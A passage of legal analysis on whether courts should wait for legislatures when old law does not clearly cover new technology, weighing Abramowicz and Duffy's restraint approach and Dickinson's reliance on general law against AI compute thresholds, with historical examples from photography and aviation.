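Abramowicz and Duffy themselves argue that courts should hold back unless old law clearly covers a new technology, and this argument does not depend on thresholds. They borrow the idea from the major questions doctrine, under which the US Supreme Court requires clear authority from Congress before an agency can decide a question of great economic and political importance.

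Two copyright decisions from 1866, both of which Abramowicz and Duffy approve of, show what they mean. In *Wood v. Abbott*, the court held that a photograph was not a "print" under an 1831 statute, which was passed before photographic prints existed. Congress had by then passed a new law that covered photographs. In *Rossiter v. Hall*, another court held that photographing a protected engraving did "copy" it, because Congress had plainly meant that word to be general.

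Applied to AI, their approach would have courts excuse chatbot makers from liability for libel, at least while the technology is young. Otherwise, they fear, the spread of falsehoods alone could decide the fate of language models, which have many other drawbacks and benefits. They also want judges to accommodate the technology provisionally when a case requires new law, and their summary of the article calls powered flight an excellent historical example. They admit that the approach will usually act as a "one-way ratchet" against regulation.

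None of this counts against a compute threshold that a legislature enacts today, because such a statute is explicitly about AI. But it could matter later, if new technology makes the threshold outdated. Suppose that in 2040 developers build capable systems by a process in which counting training operations makes little sense. A court that followed Abramowicz and Duffy might hold that the old threshold did not cover those systems, and wait for the legislature to act, though this again extends their argument.

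They consider the objection that the legislature may do nothing while unscrupulous people exploit the gap. They answer that no regulation may be better than incoherent regulation, that a court's ruling can be hard to undo later, and that general laws, such as those against fraud, still apply. They give these answers when discussing cryptocurrency, where the usual harm is financial. The answers are less persuasive for irreversible harms.

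The airspace cases offer the best reply to Abramowicz and Duffy. Judges in the 1930s applied property law's old ideas of use and possession to aeroplanes, rather than declaring that the law did not cover them and waiting. They allowed high flights but still protected people from flights that damaged their enjoyment of the land. Up to a point, this was the provisional accommodation that Abramowicz and Duffy recommend, but it worked because the older law had a purpose that judges could apply to the new machine, as Claeys argues. Courts have less reason to hold back where an old rule has such a purpose, as the law of negligence does.

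*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) relies much more heavily on old law. It argues that the general law of torts, contracts and crimes can already govern AI, and that statutes written for one technology tend to be brittle and to favour established companies. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) adds that good policy comes from experience, and that regulating new tools such as AI companions too early cuts the learning short. A fixed compute threshold is about as specific to one technology as a rule can be, so the charge of brittleness fits it well.

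Abramowicz and Duffy would have courts wait for legislatures, while Dickinson would have legislatures leave most of the work to courts. Either plan could be reasonable if the other institution did its part. But if courts followed Abramowicz and Duffy and legislatures followed Dickinson, a person harmed by an AI system might get help from neither. Both plans also depend on learning from experience. That suited aviation, where people could watch many low flights and small quarrels before they settled the rules. It would also suit frequent, small harms from AI, such as errors that affect people's reputations. It suits an engineered epidemic poorly, because the first one could do more harm than any rule would have done.
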